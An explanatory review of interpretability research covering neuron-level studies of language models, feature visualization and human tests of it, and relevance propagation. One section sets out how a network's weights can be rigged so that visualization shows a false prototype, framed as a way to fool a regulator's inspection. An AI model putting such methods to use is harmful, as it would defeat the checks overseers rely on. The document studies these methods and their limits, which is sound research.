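The best-known evidence for superposition was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature over several units for dogs. Gao reports that these units detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as dogs and cars do in many photographs. Cammarata adds that no later unit uses the supposed combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

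In another experiment that Gao describes, Cammarata shrank one InceptionV1 layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were easy to interpret, although the theory of superposition seemed to imply that they would mix concepts. One of them, for curves and rings, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. A harder test is possible, because curves and circles occur together in most photographs and superposition suits concepts that do not.

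Cammarata thinks most of the seemingly arbitrary mixing in a neuron is "recursive generalization", in which the neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata also tracked the least interpretable neurons he could find while retraining the original InceptionV1, and they too expanded to related things. Tracking neurons during training matters because people can invent a plausible chain of steps between almost any two things after the fact. But even a real history only explains why a neuron responds to certain things. The neuron still responds to all of them, so a prototype that reads "do it yourself" would give no hint of "iy".

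### Counting the jobs of a neuron

Cammarata's estimate for language models counts poles instead of neurons. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(g)·u

Both g and u are weighted sums of the neuron's inputs. SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU. Its value is close to g when g is large and close to zero when g is far below zero, so g works like a gate. When the gate is open, u determines whether the activation is positive or negative. These two signs are called poles, and a neuron can have a different function at each.

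Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

The toy layer with three concepts shows why such a count cannot by itself rule out superposition. Its first unit is positive for A and negative for both B and C, and its second unit is positive for B and negative for C. Three of the four poles each stand for one concept, even though the layer stores more concepts than it has units.

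The count also depends on which activations are strong enough to include. One neuron in Qwen3-32B responds strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of that era. Cammarata's figure rises if only strong activations count. In small samples that he examined more closely, about 97 percent were not arbitrary mixtures. The cut-off can be a percentile of all activations or a fraction of the strongest one, and he is wary of applying one standard to every neuron.

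Imperfect tools can also lower the count. Some of the Titanic neuron's seemingly unrelated activations occur where the next word is "boat". The tool missed this connection because it used only the preceding text. Cammarata puts little weight on the 90 percent figure, which he included because early readers of the essay wanted a rough number.

### Predicting a neuron from its description

A stricter test is whether a description predicts what a neuron does. Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire ran this test on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports three main results.

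The first concerns weak activations. In this mixture-of-experts model, many neurons belong to groups called experts, and a router selects a few experts for each token. Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the selected experts, keeping 320 of 4,096. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9 percent. A description that covers only strong activations therefore covers most of what matters to the predictions. Different neurons are weak on different tokens, so this result does not imply that 92.2 percent of the neurons are superfluous.

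Next, Tigges and colleagues traced how each neuron interacts with others and grouped these interactions into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode or one that far outweighed the rest. The exceptions include a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each one. A second model, given only the description, could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This was an easy test because the comparison passages were random text. Even the crude description "American places" would separate text about Colorado from most random text. In a harder test, a model used the description to predict strong activations token by token. These predictions repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron.

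The agents also used the descriptions to write prototypes. These texts activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 20 times as much text as Thompson and colleagues had searched in 2024. An agent starts with a guess about what strong inputs have in common and checks it against the activation, whereas gradient-based methods such as EPO find a strong input first and people must then guess what it shares with others.

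In 2025, Graham and colleagues found that prompts written by GPT-4o almost always did worse than their gradient-based search. The agents of 2026 appear to be much better, but beating a corpus does not show that they beat a search. A description can also produce a strong response and still be incomplete. For the small network's output, the description "x1 is large" leads to the prototype (5, 0) but misses the other one, (0, 5).

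### What a neuron adds

All these tests start from the input that makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, instead examined the neuron's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026). A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to it. They explain that a neuron's contribution is a fixed vector multiplied by the neuron's activation, which varies with the input.

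They read such vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It shows which words a model is poised to produce. A Jacobian is a table of gradients, which here record how a small change in an intermediate layer would affect the output. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, note that noisy gradients at some positions corrupt the average.

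One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output adds "John" in both cases, though the inputs alone make it look clearly polysemantic. An automated description based on when the neuron activates does not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

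The 1 percent figure and Cammarata's 90 percent measure different things, since a neuron could respond to dozens of unrelated topics and still never add two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron's output is better evidence of what it contributes, but an output such as "John" is a poor predictor of when the neuron will fire, because it presumably does not fire on every John. The lens also translates outputs into words, so it may miss contributions that correspond to no word.

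The method assumes that a vector keeps its meaning when it is scaled or added to others. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, shows that this assumption can fail. He trained one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third. Hewitt trained these vectors to behave this way, so they show that such failures are possible, but not how often they occur with a neuron's vector. The same objection applies to reading sparse autoencoder features as fixed directions.

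### Larger models, other texts and other designs

The Goodfire sparsity figure comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the increase in loss to at most 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in three other model families, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

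Tigges and colleagues left one expert in the Goodfire model untouched, although it is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert in the count, the rule kept about 18 percent of the active neurons instead of 7.8 percent, though ranking all neurons together lowered the share needed to 12 percent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens by kind. This may matter less in the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

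Neurons with clear functions are therefore not enough to make a large model readable, because nobody can follow 286,000 contributions to a single token, even if each is perfectly labelled. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) reports a related trend in "Rosetta neurons", which behave alike in independently trained models. Larger models contain more Rosetta neurons, and these are more selective, but they make up a smaller share of all neurons.

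The dataset problem that Bolukbasi and colleagues raised also remains. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire results rest on, since people most want interpretability for situations nobody anticipated. The author proposes tests on nonsense, on patterns a model must learn from the prompt itself, on system prompts and on jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safety training. A neuron that seems to represent one concept on web pages could serve a different function on any of these.

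The language models in these studies all have published weights, so no one outside the leading companies knows whether the results also hold for models whose designs are secret. Cammarata did find similar patterns in old and new convolutional networks and in transformers, which is encouraging.

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes several other researchers who are cautious about the larger claim. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the overall picture much. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

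### The remaining case for learned features

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction made the model predict text as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. His point also applies to the 2.9 percent rise in loss in the Goodfire experiment, since small differences in loss can mean large differences in ability.

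Features may not correspond to single concepts any better than neurons do. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits. Gao reports that the features in Cammarata's comparison responded several times more broadly than the neurons. If neurons work equally well, they have the advantage of being part of the network, whereas features come from a second network that can introduce errors.

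But the new results cover only neurons in the middle of a transformer's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer made up of ordinary units with a nonlinear function. No nonlinear function acts on the numbers in the residual stream one at a time, so there is less reason to expect each of them to stand for something on its own. Sparse autoencoders can be trained on the residual stream, the outputs of attention heads or any other layer, and they can pick out a concept that is spread over many neurons.

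For prototypes, the direct evidence is mixed. In tests by Yamauchi and colleagues, sparse autoencoder features were far better targets than single units in a vision transformer, but somewhat worse in a convolutional network.

Some researchers now regard the choice as less urgent. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted substantially towards work that can help with safety soon, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words.

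## Do generated inputs show how a network treats real ones?

The search for a prototype usually starts from noise and often produces an image unlike any photograph. People use this image to predict how a unit responds to photographs, which assumes that the network treats both kinds of image alike. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined that assumption in *Don't trust your eyes*. They call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's prototype without changing the unit's behaviour on relevant test data.

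### A feather unit with a donut for a prototype

Geirhos and colleagues first built networks in which the assumption fails completely. They took the image network InceptionV1 and two of its class units, F for "feather" and D for "donut". They then trained a small detector, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a picture from any stage of a prototype search. Three more units complete the circuit:

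B = max(0, D − k·E)
C = max(0, F + k·E − k)
A = B + C

The constant k is larger than any activation of D or F, and A takes the place of the feather unit. With k = 100 and some invented activations, the circuit works like this:

| Picture | D | F | E | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Picture from a search | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

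On photographs, unit A copies the feather unit. During a search for an input that activates A, it copies the donut unit, D, so the gradient comes only from D and the search produces an image of a donut.

The detector can easily distinguish pictures produced by a search from photographs, because they look nothing like photographs at any stage of the search. It was right on 99.49 percent of held-out pictures. Geirhos and colleagues attached a copy of the circuit to every unit in the last layer, which gave each class the prototype of the class 100 places further along the list. The network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet (the share of photographs for which its first choice is correct) fell only from 69.146 to 68.744 percent. They also replaced D with a unit whose weights contain a picture, and a search then produced the Mona Lisa.

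Geirhos and colleagues' second method needs no detector. It relies on generated pictures exciting units much more strongly than photographs do. Next to each unit, they place a "silent" unit with a bias so negative that it outputs zero for every training photograph. Once a search pushes the activation beyond the natural range, the silent unit switches on and steers the search from then on. In a ResNet-50 network, this gave all 512 units of one layer nearly the same prototype without changing accuracy.

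Suppose that neither input to the small network ever exceeds 4 in real data, and someone adds 3·max(0, x1 + 2·x2 − 12) to the output. The added term is zero for every real input. A search without a penalty climbs from (3, 2) along x1 as before, until the new unit switches on at (9, 2). The search then moves to (13, 8), (17, 14), (21, 20) and (25, 26), and from there x2 grows more than twice as fast as x1. A user would conclude that the network responds mainly to x2. With the earlier penalty of λ = 0.1, the search would stop at (5, 0) and never switch on the new unit. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a search for moderate activations might avoid silent units in real networks too, but they expect a determined attacker would then adapt the trick.

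### Prototypes in an unmodified network

Few networks contain such circuits, so it matters more in practice whether ordinary networks also treat prototypes and photographs differently. If a prototype for "cat" shows the features a network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats in the layers before the last. Geirhos and colleagues checked this in InceptionV1, layer by layer, for ten randomly chosen classes with ten prototypes each. They used class units because it is clear what those units should respond to.

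For each pair of pictures, the researchers computed the rank correlation between their activations in each layer. They then rescaled the results so that 1 is the typical similarity of two photographs of the same class, and 0 that of two photographs of different classes. Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, prototypes and photographs of the same class scored close to 0, so photographs of cats were about as similar to the cat prototype as to photographs of flowers or pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

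Any unfamiliar picture might produce this result, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with NINCO, a collection of photographs of things outside ImageNet's classes. Two NINCO photographs of the same kind of thing still activated more similar sets of units than a prototype and a matching ImageNet photograph did, except in the last few layers.

A mismatch in the early layers matters little, since those layers respond to edges and colours, which can differ between two good pictures of a cat. The mismatch in the middle layers, where units respond to textures and parts of objects, is harder to dismiss. But the result covers only class units in one network, using one search method from 2017, and it may not apply to the prototypes of hidden units.

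Passing this test would not prove that a prototype is accurate either. Geirhos and colleagues imagine training data in which every cow stands on grass, and a unit that responds only to the grass. A realistic prototype of a cow on grass would pass, although it would not reveal that the unit ignores the cow. A strange picture that correctly exposes a shortcut might fail, because the test measures closeness to real data.

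### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a theorem about what prototypes can guarantee. It concerns a function f whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1. A user learns where f is highest and lowest and its values there, as a perfect search would show. The user then predicts f for other inputs by any rule.

Without looking at any pictures, a user can always guess the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum and never be wrong by more than half the range. By the theorem, no rule can guarantee anything better. For any rule and any f, there is another function of the same type, with the same highest and lowest points, for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range at some input. This holds for neural networks in general, networks trained to minimize their error, functions made of straight pieces, and functions that only rise or only fall.

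Two functions of a single input x illustrate the proof:

f1 = max(0, 2x − 1)
f2 = min(1, 2x)

Small ReLU networks can compute both f1 and f2. Each function has its minimum, 0, at x = 0 and its maximum, 1, at x = 1, but at x = 0.5, f1 is 0 and f2 is 1. A user who knows only the extremes cannot even tell whether the value at 0.5 is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Stronger assumptions about the function help little. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the unavoidable error is still at least a quarter of the range. Among the types that Geirhos and colleagues analysed, only constant functions and straight-line functions of one input allow exact prediction in every case. Some weaker predictions are possible when there is a known, low limit on how fast the function can change.

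The theorem means that prototypes cannot guarantee correct predictions of a unit's response, but they may still be useful. It shows only that the rule fails badly for at least one function, on at least one input. Geirhos and colleagues describe how often trained networks contain such units as an open problem, and they accept that a person may predict a particular unit well. The theorem is also no reason to prefer photographs to prototypes, because knowing the five or ten photographs that excite a unit most does not determine its response to the rest.

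The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1 by measuring how much the gradient's direction changed in the first steps of a search. Units whose gradient turned less were somewhat easier for people to interpret (a correlation of −0.36 between the turning angle and people's scores). A second measure of simplicity showed no such relation, and the researchers consider the finding preliminary.

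### Can people predict activations from prototypes?

Experiments with people can test how often prototypes mislead in practice. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference images for a channel of InceptionV1. Some references excited the channel strongly and others hardly at all. Participants then had to pick which of two new photographs excited the channel strongly. In some trials the references were prototypes made with the method of Olah and colleagues, and in others they were natural examples (photographs from ImageNet).

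Ten people took part in the main experiment, in which Borowski and colleagues had included natural examples only as a simple baseline for the prototypes to beat. Participants chose correctly in 82 percent of trials with prototypes and 92 percent with natural examples; chance was 50 percent. When they were right, they also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with natural examples. A second experiment with 23 people confirmed the advantage of natural examples and found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. With a single strongly activating reference image, accuracy was 65 percent for prototypes and 73 percent for natural examples.

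This task may favor photographs, because participants can match one photograph to another by overall appearance. Prototypes should have the advantage when someone needs to separate the cause of a response from things that merely accompany it, such as a dog's eyes from the rest of its face. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that excites a unit, each with a square patch hiding a different part, and had to say which copy excited the unit more.

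The experiment tested 323 online participants and two of the researchers. Each online participant saw only one kind of reference. People who saw prototypes were right in 68 percent of trials, and people who saw natural examples or other kinds of reference were right in 66 to 67 percent. People who saw no references reached 60 percent, perhaps because a patch over the main object usually does more damage. Prototypes improved accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and the other references improved it by 6 to 7. Showing prototypes and photographs together, as many researchers recommend, did not improve accuracy further.

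In this test natural examples no longer did better than prototypes, so their advantage in the earlier experiment probably depends partly on matching whole photographs. But prototypes did not do better either, although their supporters recommend them for this task.

### Larger and newer networks

Both experiments used InceptionV1. A larger network might have room to give each concept its own unit, which would make its units easier to interpret. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, 2023) tested this with the first of the two tasks on 767 units from nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks.

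Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made units easier to interpret. For every network, people scored about 80 percent with natural examples and lower with prototypes. Prototypes helped more for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, but natural examples still helped far more.

These scores came from the easiest possible questions, in which the two test photographs were the ones that activated the unit most and least in all of ImageNet. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the choice slightly harder by using less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural examples and fell almost to chance with prototypes. The theorem gives reason to expect this difficulty, since the highest and lowest points reveal least about the values in between. The 82 percent in the first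 experiment is therefore weak evidence of how well people can predict a unit's response to an ordinary photograph.

A control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on some of the scores. It repeated the 2023 task but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Guessing would give 50 percent, but participants scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, presumably because they could rule out the test photograph that resembled the weakly activating references. In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83 percent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 percent, but measured against these baselines, the transformer's units appear easier to interpret.

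Participants may find it easier to rule out the wrong photograph when the weakly activating references are photographs too. This could explain part of the lead of natural examples over prototypes in the gap between 82 and 92 percent. It cannot explain the gap between 65 and 73 percent, because those participants saw one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

To compare networks more fairly, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two other tasks. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature to respond in a new photograph, or described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on six vision transformers, which avoids some of the difficulty with polysemantic units. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 86, and four newer general-purpose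 models of similar size scored between 71 and 80. DINOv2 had the lowest score, although participants were most confident when describing its features.

Like the 2023 study, the new one found that better networks are not necessarily easier to interpret. But with only six networks, it could easily have missed a moderate relation between ability and interpretability. It also can't show whether prototypes are more helpful than photographs, because participants saw a prototype, nine photographs and heatmaps together.

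### Replies to the criticism

The fooling methods require control over the network's weights, which outsiders rarely have, and Geirhos and colleagues agree that most developers have no wish to deceive anyone. Their concern is a company that must let a regulator inspect its model. Such a company controls the weights and could prepare the model for an inspection method it knows in advance. A thorough inspector might still catch the donut trick, since the original feather and donut units keep their own prototypes and each altered class needs extra wiring. These limits apply only to manipulated networks, and they don't explain why an unmodified InceptionV1 processes prototypes so differently from real images, or why people learn so little from prototypes.

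Another reply is that natural examples are limited too, because they show only what the dataset holds. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that searching a dataset can miss informative images, but adds that hand-made regularizers may also introduce biases. Natural examples can also be manipulated. Geirhos and colleagues cite Nanfack and others, who changed which photographs excite a unit most without changing its prototype.

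The human experiments hardly test this blind spot. The natural examples and the test photographs both came from ImageNet, so the experiments could not reveal whether natural examples miss a unit's response to something absent from ImageNet. The experiment with patches comes closest, since it tests whether people can separate features that occur together in the dataset, and prototypes had no clear advantage there. The results are a good reason to start with natural examples when studying how a network treats ordinary photographs, but they give no reason to prefer them for unusual inputs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using prototypes to form hypotheses rather than to confirm them, and always alongside other methods.

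Researchers have tested the third defence, that newer regularizers narrow the gap, more directly than the others, but only against older prototypes. The experiment with 174 people that favoured MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency, used the task with patches. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), it covered only units in the output layer, and its control group saw no visualizations.

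*VITAL*, which matches a prototype's internal features to those of real images, reports a similar test with 42 people. For nine hidden units of ResNet-50, participants were right 95 percent of the time with VITAL's images, 89 percent with MACO's and 87 percent with those from the older Fourier method. For four class units, the figures were 100, 93 and 90 percent. These scores are far above the 68 percent reported in 2021, but with so few units, the choice of units could account for much of the difference. The test did not include natural examples, so it cannot show whether the new prototypes work as well as they do.

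The method's dependence on photographs further complicates the comparison. It matches 50 reference photographs for each class unit. When the researchers added 20 photographs from outside the class, the share of prototypes that a separate image model recognized fell from 67 to 47 percent. A prototype made this way partly misses what the photographs miss. These prototypes would probably do better in the layer-by-layer comparison of Geirhos and colleagues, because the method adjusts each image to produce natural activations in several layers. But a good result would be weak evidence that a prototype shows what the unit responds to.

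## How does relevance propagation divide an output among the inputs?

Relevance propagation explains how a network treats one particular photograph, which prototypes do poorly. Much of its design addresses the shortcomings of earlier, simpler methods based on the gradient.

### What the gradient can answer

Sensitivity analysis squares the slope of the output f for each input feature:

R_i = (∂f/∂x_i)²

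At (3, 2) the small network's gradient is (1, 0), so x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. The scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, not to the output of 3, and they would be the same at (300, 2). Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that this problem affects even a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its gradient is the list of weights, so a feature can score highly even when it is absent.

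*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a scooter photograph in which pixels of empty street have high sensitivity scores, because adding motorbike-like shapes there would raise the "scooter" score.

Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

R_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

A feature now gets a nonzero score only if it is present as well as influential. At (3, 2) the scores are 3 and 0, which add up to the output. This holds for every ReLU network without biases, because multiplying all the inputs by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. But the scores can still jump when the gradient does, and such jumps made the "barbell" gradient so unstable from one video frame to the next. According to Samek and colleagues' 2020 survey, the number of places where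 the gradient jumps can grow exponentially with a network's depth.

Averaging can reduce this noise. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. Integrated gradients, the method that *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced, averages it along a straight path from a baseline input x̃ to the real one:

R_i = (x_i − x̃_i) · (average of ∂f/∂x_i along the path)

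These scores add up to f(x) − f(x̃). In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient stays constant along the path from zero, so a baseline of zero gives the same scores as gradient × input. Samek and colleagues therefore averaged over several paths from random points near zero.

### Conservation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a different approach, which they named layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It uses the network's layers one at a time, starting with the output score as the relevance of the output unit. Each unit k then sends a share of its relevance, R_{j←k}, to every unit j that feeds into it. The shares must satisfy two equations:

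Σ_j R_{j←k} = R_k
R_j = Σ_k R_{j←k}

A unit passes on exactly as much relevance as it has (the first equation), and its relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from above (the second). The total relevance in every layer, including the input, therefore equals the output. Montavon and colleagues compare this to electric current, where the amount flowing into a junction of wires equals the amount flowing out.

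Conservation alone is a weak requirement. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) note in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that a method could satisfy it by dividing the score equally among all pixels or by giving the whole score to the first pixel. The usefulness of the result therefore depends on the propagation rule, the formula for dividing relevance at a layer.

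The simplest rule is proportional. Unit j contributes a_j·w_jk to the weighted sum of unit k, so it receives the same proportion of that unit's relevance:

R_j = Σ_k (a_j·w_jk / z_k) · R_k

Here z_k is the weighted sum of unit k before the ReLU, including the bias. Later papers call this rule the 0-rule. For the input (3, 2), the three hidden units of the small network contribute 0.5, 0 and 2.5 to the output of 3, and these contributions are their relevances.

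The next step divides the hidden units' relevance between x1 and x2. The unit h3 adds the inputs, so its relevance of 2.5 splits in the ratio 3 to 2, giving 1.5 to x1 and 1 to x2. The unit h1 subtracts x2 from x1, so the inputs contribute 3 and −2, which add up to 1. Its relevance of 0.5 therefore splits into 0.5 · 3/1 = 1.5 for x1 and 0.5 · (−2)/1 = −1 for x2. Altogether x1 receives 3 and x2 receives 0.

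This matches gradient × input, and Samek and colleagues show why. If each unit's relevance is its activation times a factor, R_j = a_j·c_j, the 0-rule becomes

c_j = Σ_k w_jk · (a_k / z_k) · c_k

For a ReLU unit, a_k/z_k is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The formula then matches the one backpropagation uses to compute gradients, so the factor for each input is the gradient of the output with respect to that input. Applying the 0-rule to every layer of a ReLU network without biases therefore gives the same result as gradient × input, including its noise.

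Biases also disturb conservation. If a unit's inputs contribute 3 and its bias is 1, the weighted sum is 4, so the inputs receive only three quarters of the unit's relevance and the bias receives the rest. With a bias of −1, the weighted sum is 2, and the inputs receive one and a half times the unit's relevance. Bach and colleagues suggest that a user can divide the difference among the inputs if necessary.

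### Rules for opposing contributions

The 0-rule can divide a small relevance into larger positive and negative amounts, as at h1, where it splits 0.5 into 1.5 and −1. These amounts grow as a unit's positive and negative contributions get closer to cancelling. Several other rules limit this effect.

The ε-rule adds a small number ε (epsilon) to the denominator, with the same sign as z_k:

R_j = Σ_k (a_j·w_jk / (z_k + ε·sign(z_k))) · R_k

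With ε = 1 in the lower layer of the small network, h1 passes on half of its relevance and h3 passes on five sixths. The rule thus weakens the influence of units with small weighted sums, but it also loses some relevance.

The αβ-rule divides positive and negative contributions separately. Writing w⁺ for a weight's positive part and w⁻ for its negative part, and assuming activations that are never negative, it is

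R_j = Σ_k (α · a_j·w⁺_jk / Σ_j a_j·w⁺_jk − β · a_j·w⁻_jk / Σ_j a_j·w⁻_jk) · R_k

with α − β = 1 and β not negative. (Bach and colleagues write α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign.) With α = 2 and β = 1, known as α2β1, h1 sends 1 to x1 and −0.5 to x2. The unit h3 has no negative contributions, so a program must use α = 1 there to conserve relevance. With α = 1 and β = 0, or α1β0, the negative term disappears for every unit, and h1 sends its whole 0.5 to x1.

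The γ-rule keeps both kinds of contribution in one fraction but strengthens the positive weights by a factor of 1 + γ (gamma):

R_j = Σ_k (a_j·(w_jk + γ·w⁺_jk) / Σ_j a_j·(w_jk + γ·w⁺_jk)) · R_k

With γ = 1, the contributions to h1 count as 6 and −2, so it sends out 0.75 and −0.25. Setting γ to zero gives the 0-rule, and a very large γ gives almost the same result as α1β0. (When a layer has biases, the sum in the denominator includes them.)

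| Rule in the lower layer, at (3, 2) | Relevance of x1 | Relevance of x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-rule, same as gradient × input | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| ε-rule, ε = 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| α2β1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| α1β0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The four rules that conserve relevance differ only in how they treat x2 at unit h1, where x2 lowers the activation. The 0-rule counts this negative contribution in full, and the α1β0 rule ignores it.

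### Where one input overtakes the other

The choice matters most when the inputs are nearly equal. The table follows x1 as it passes x2 = 2.

| Input | Output | Relevance with α1β0 | Relevance with the 0-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.9, 2) | 2 | 0.95 and 1.05 | 0 and 2 |
| (2.1, 2) | 2.1 | 1.1 and 1 | 2.1 and 0 |

The output and the relevance under α1β0 hardly change, but under the 0-rule almost all of the relevance jumps from one input to the other. h1 is again the cause. At (2.1, 2), its activation is 0.1 and its relevance is only 0.05, yet it sends 1.05 to x1 and −1 to x2. Just before x1 exceeds x2, h2 does the reverse.

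In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues call the absence of such jumps explanation continuity. They measure it by the largest change in relevance for a given change in the input. In one test, they moved a handwritten "2" across a digit classifier's field of view and added up the relevance in each quarter of the image. The network's output varied relatively little, but the scores from sensitivity analysis and gradient × input varied strongly. The scores from LRP with α1β0 and a related rule for pixels were reasonably steady. Continuity does not make a division correct, since splitting the output equally between x1 and x2 would also be continuous.

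### Shapley values

Game theory offers another standard for dividing an output. Lloyd Shapley's method, from 1953, divides the joint earnings of a group among its members. It considers every order in which the members could join, records how much each one adds on joining, and averages these amounts. Applied to a network, the members are input features, and the earnings are the output when only some features are present. For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

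φ_i = Σ_S (|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n!) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where S runs over all sets of features without i, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output with only those features present.

A user must decide what "absent" means. If it means a value of zero, the small network outputs 3 with x1 alone, 2 with x2 alone, and 3 with both. When x1 comes first, it adds 3 and x2 adds nothing. When x2 comes first, it adds 2 and x1 adds 1. The averages are 2 for x1 and 1 for x2, which match the α1β0 scores. The two methods agree for all non-negative inputs to this network. When x1 is larger, both give x1 − x2/2 to x1 and x2/2 to x2.

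LRP scores do not always match Shapley values. The two-unit network max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2) computes the same function as the original, so its Shapley values are also 2 and 1. At (3, 2), its hidden units have relevance 1 and 2. The α1β0 rule assigns all of the first unit's relevance to x1 and all of the second's to x2, giving scores of 1 and 2. LRP therefore credits x2 with twice as much as x1 in this network, but half as much in the original. This is a serious fault if relevance is meant to explain the function, but less clearly so if it is meant to trace the steps, because the two networks use x2 differently.

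Shapley values also depend on a choice, the value that stands in for an absent input. If that value is 2 instead of zero, the Shapley values at (3, 2) are 1 and 0, which add up to the difference between the output of 3 and the baseline output of 2. Calculating them also requires the output for every set of features, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 2^50,176 such sets. LRP takes about three times as long as running the network once. Samek and colleagues computed 204 LRP explanations per second for VGG-16, compared with 5.8 for integrated gradients and 2.4 for occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls.

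### Deriving the α1β0 rule

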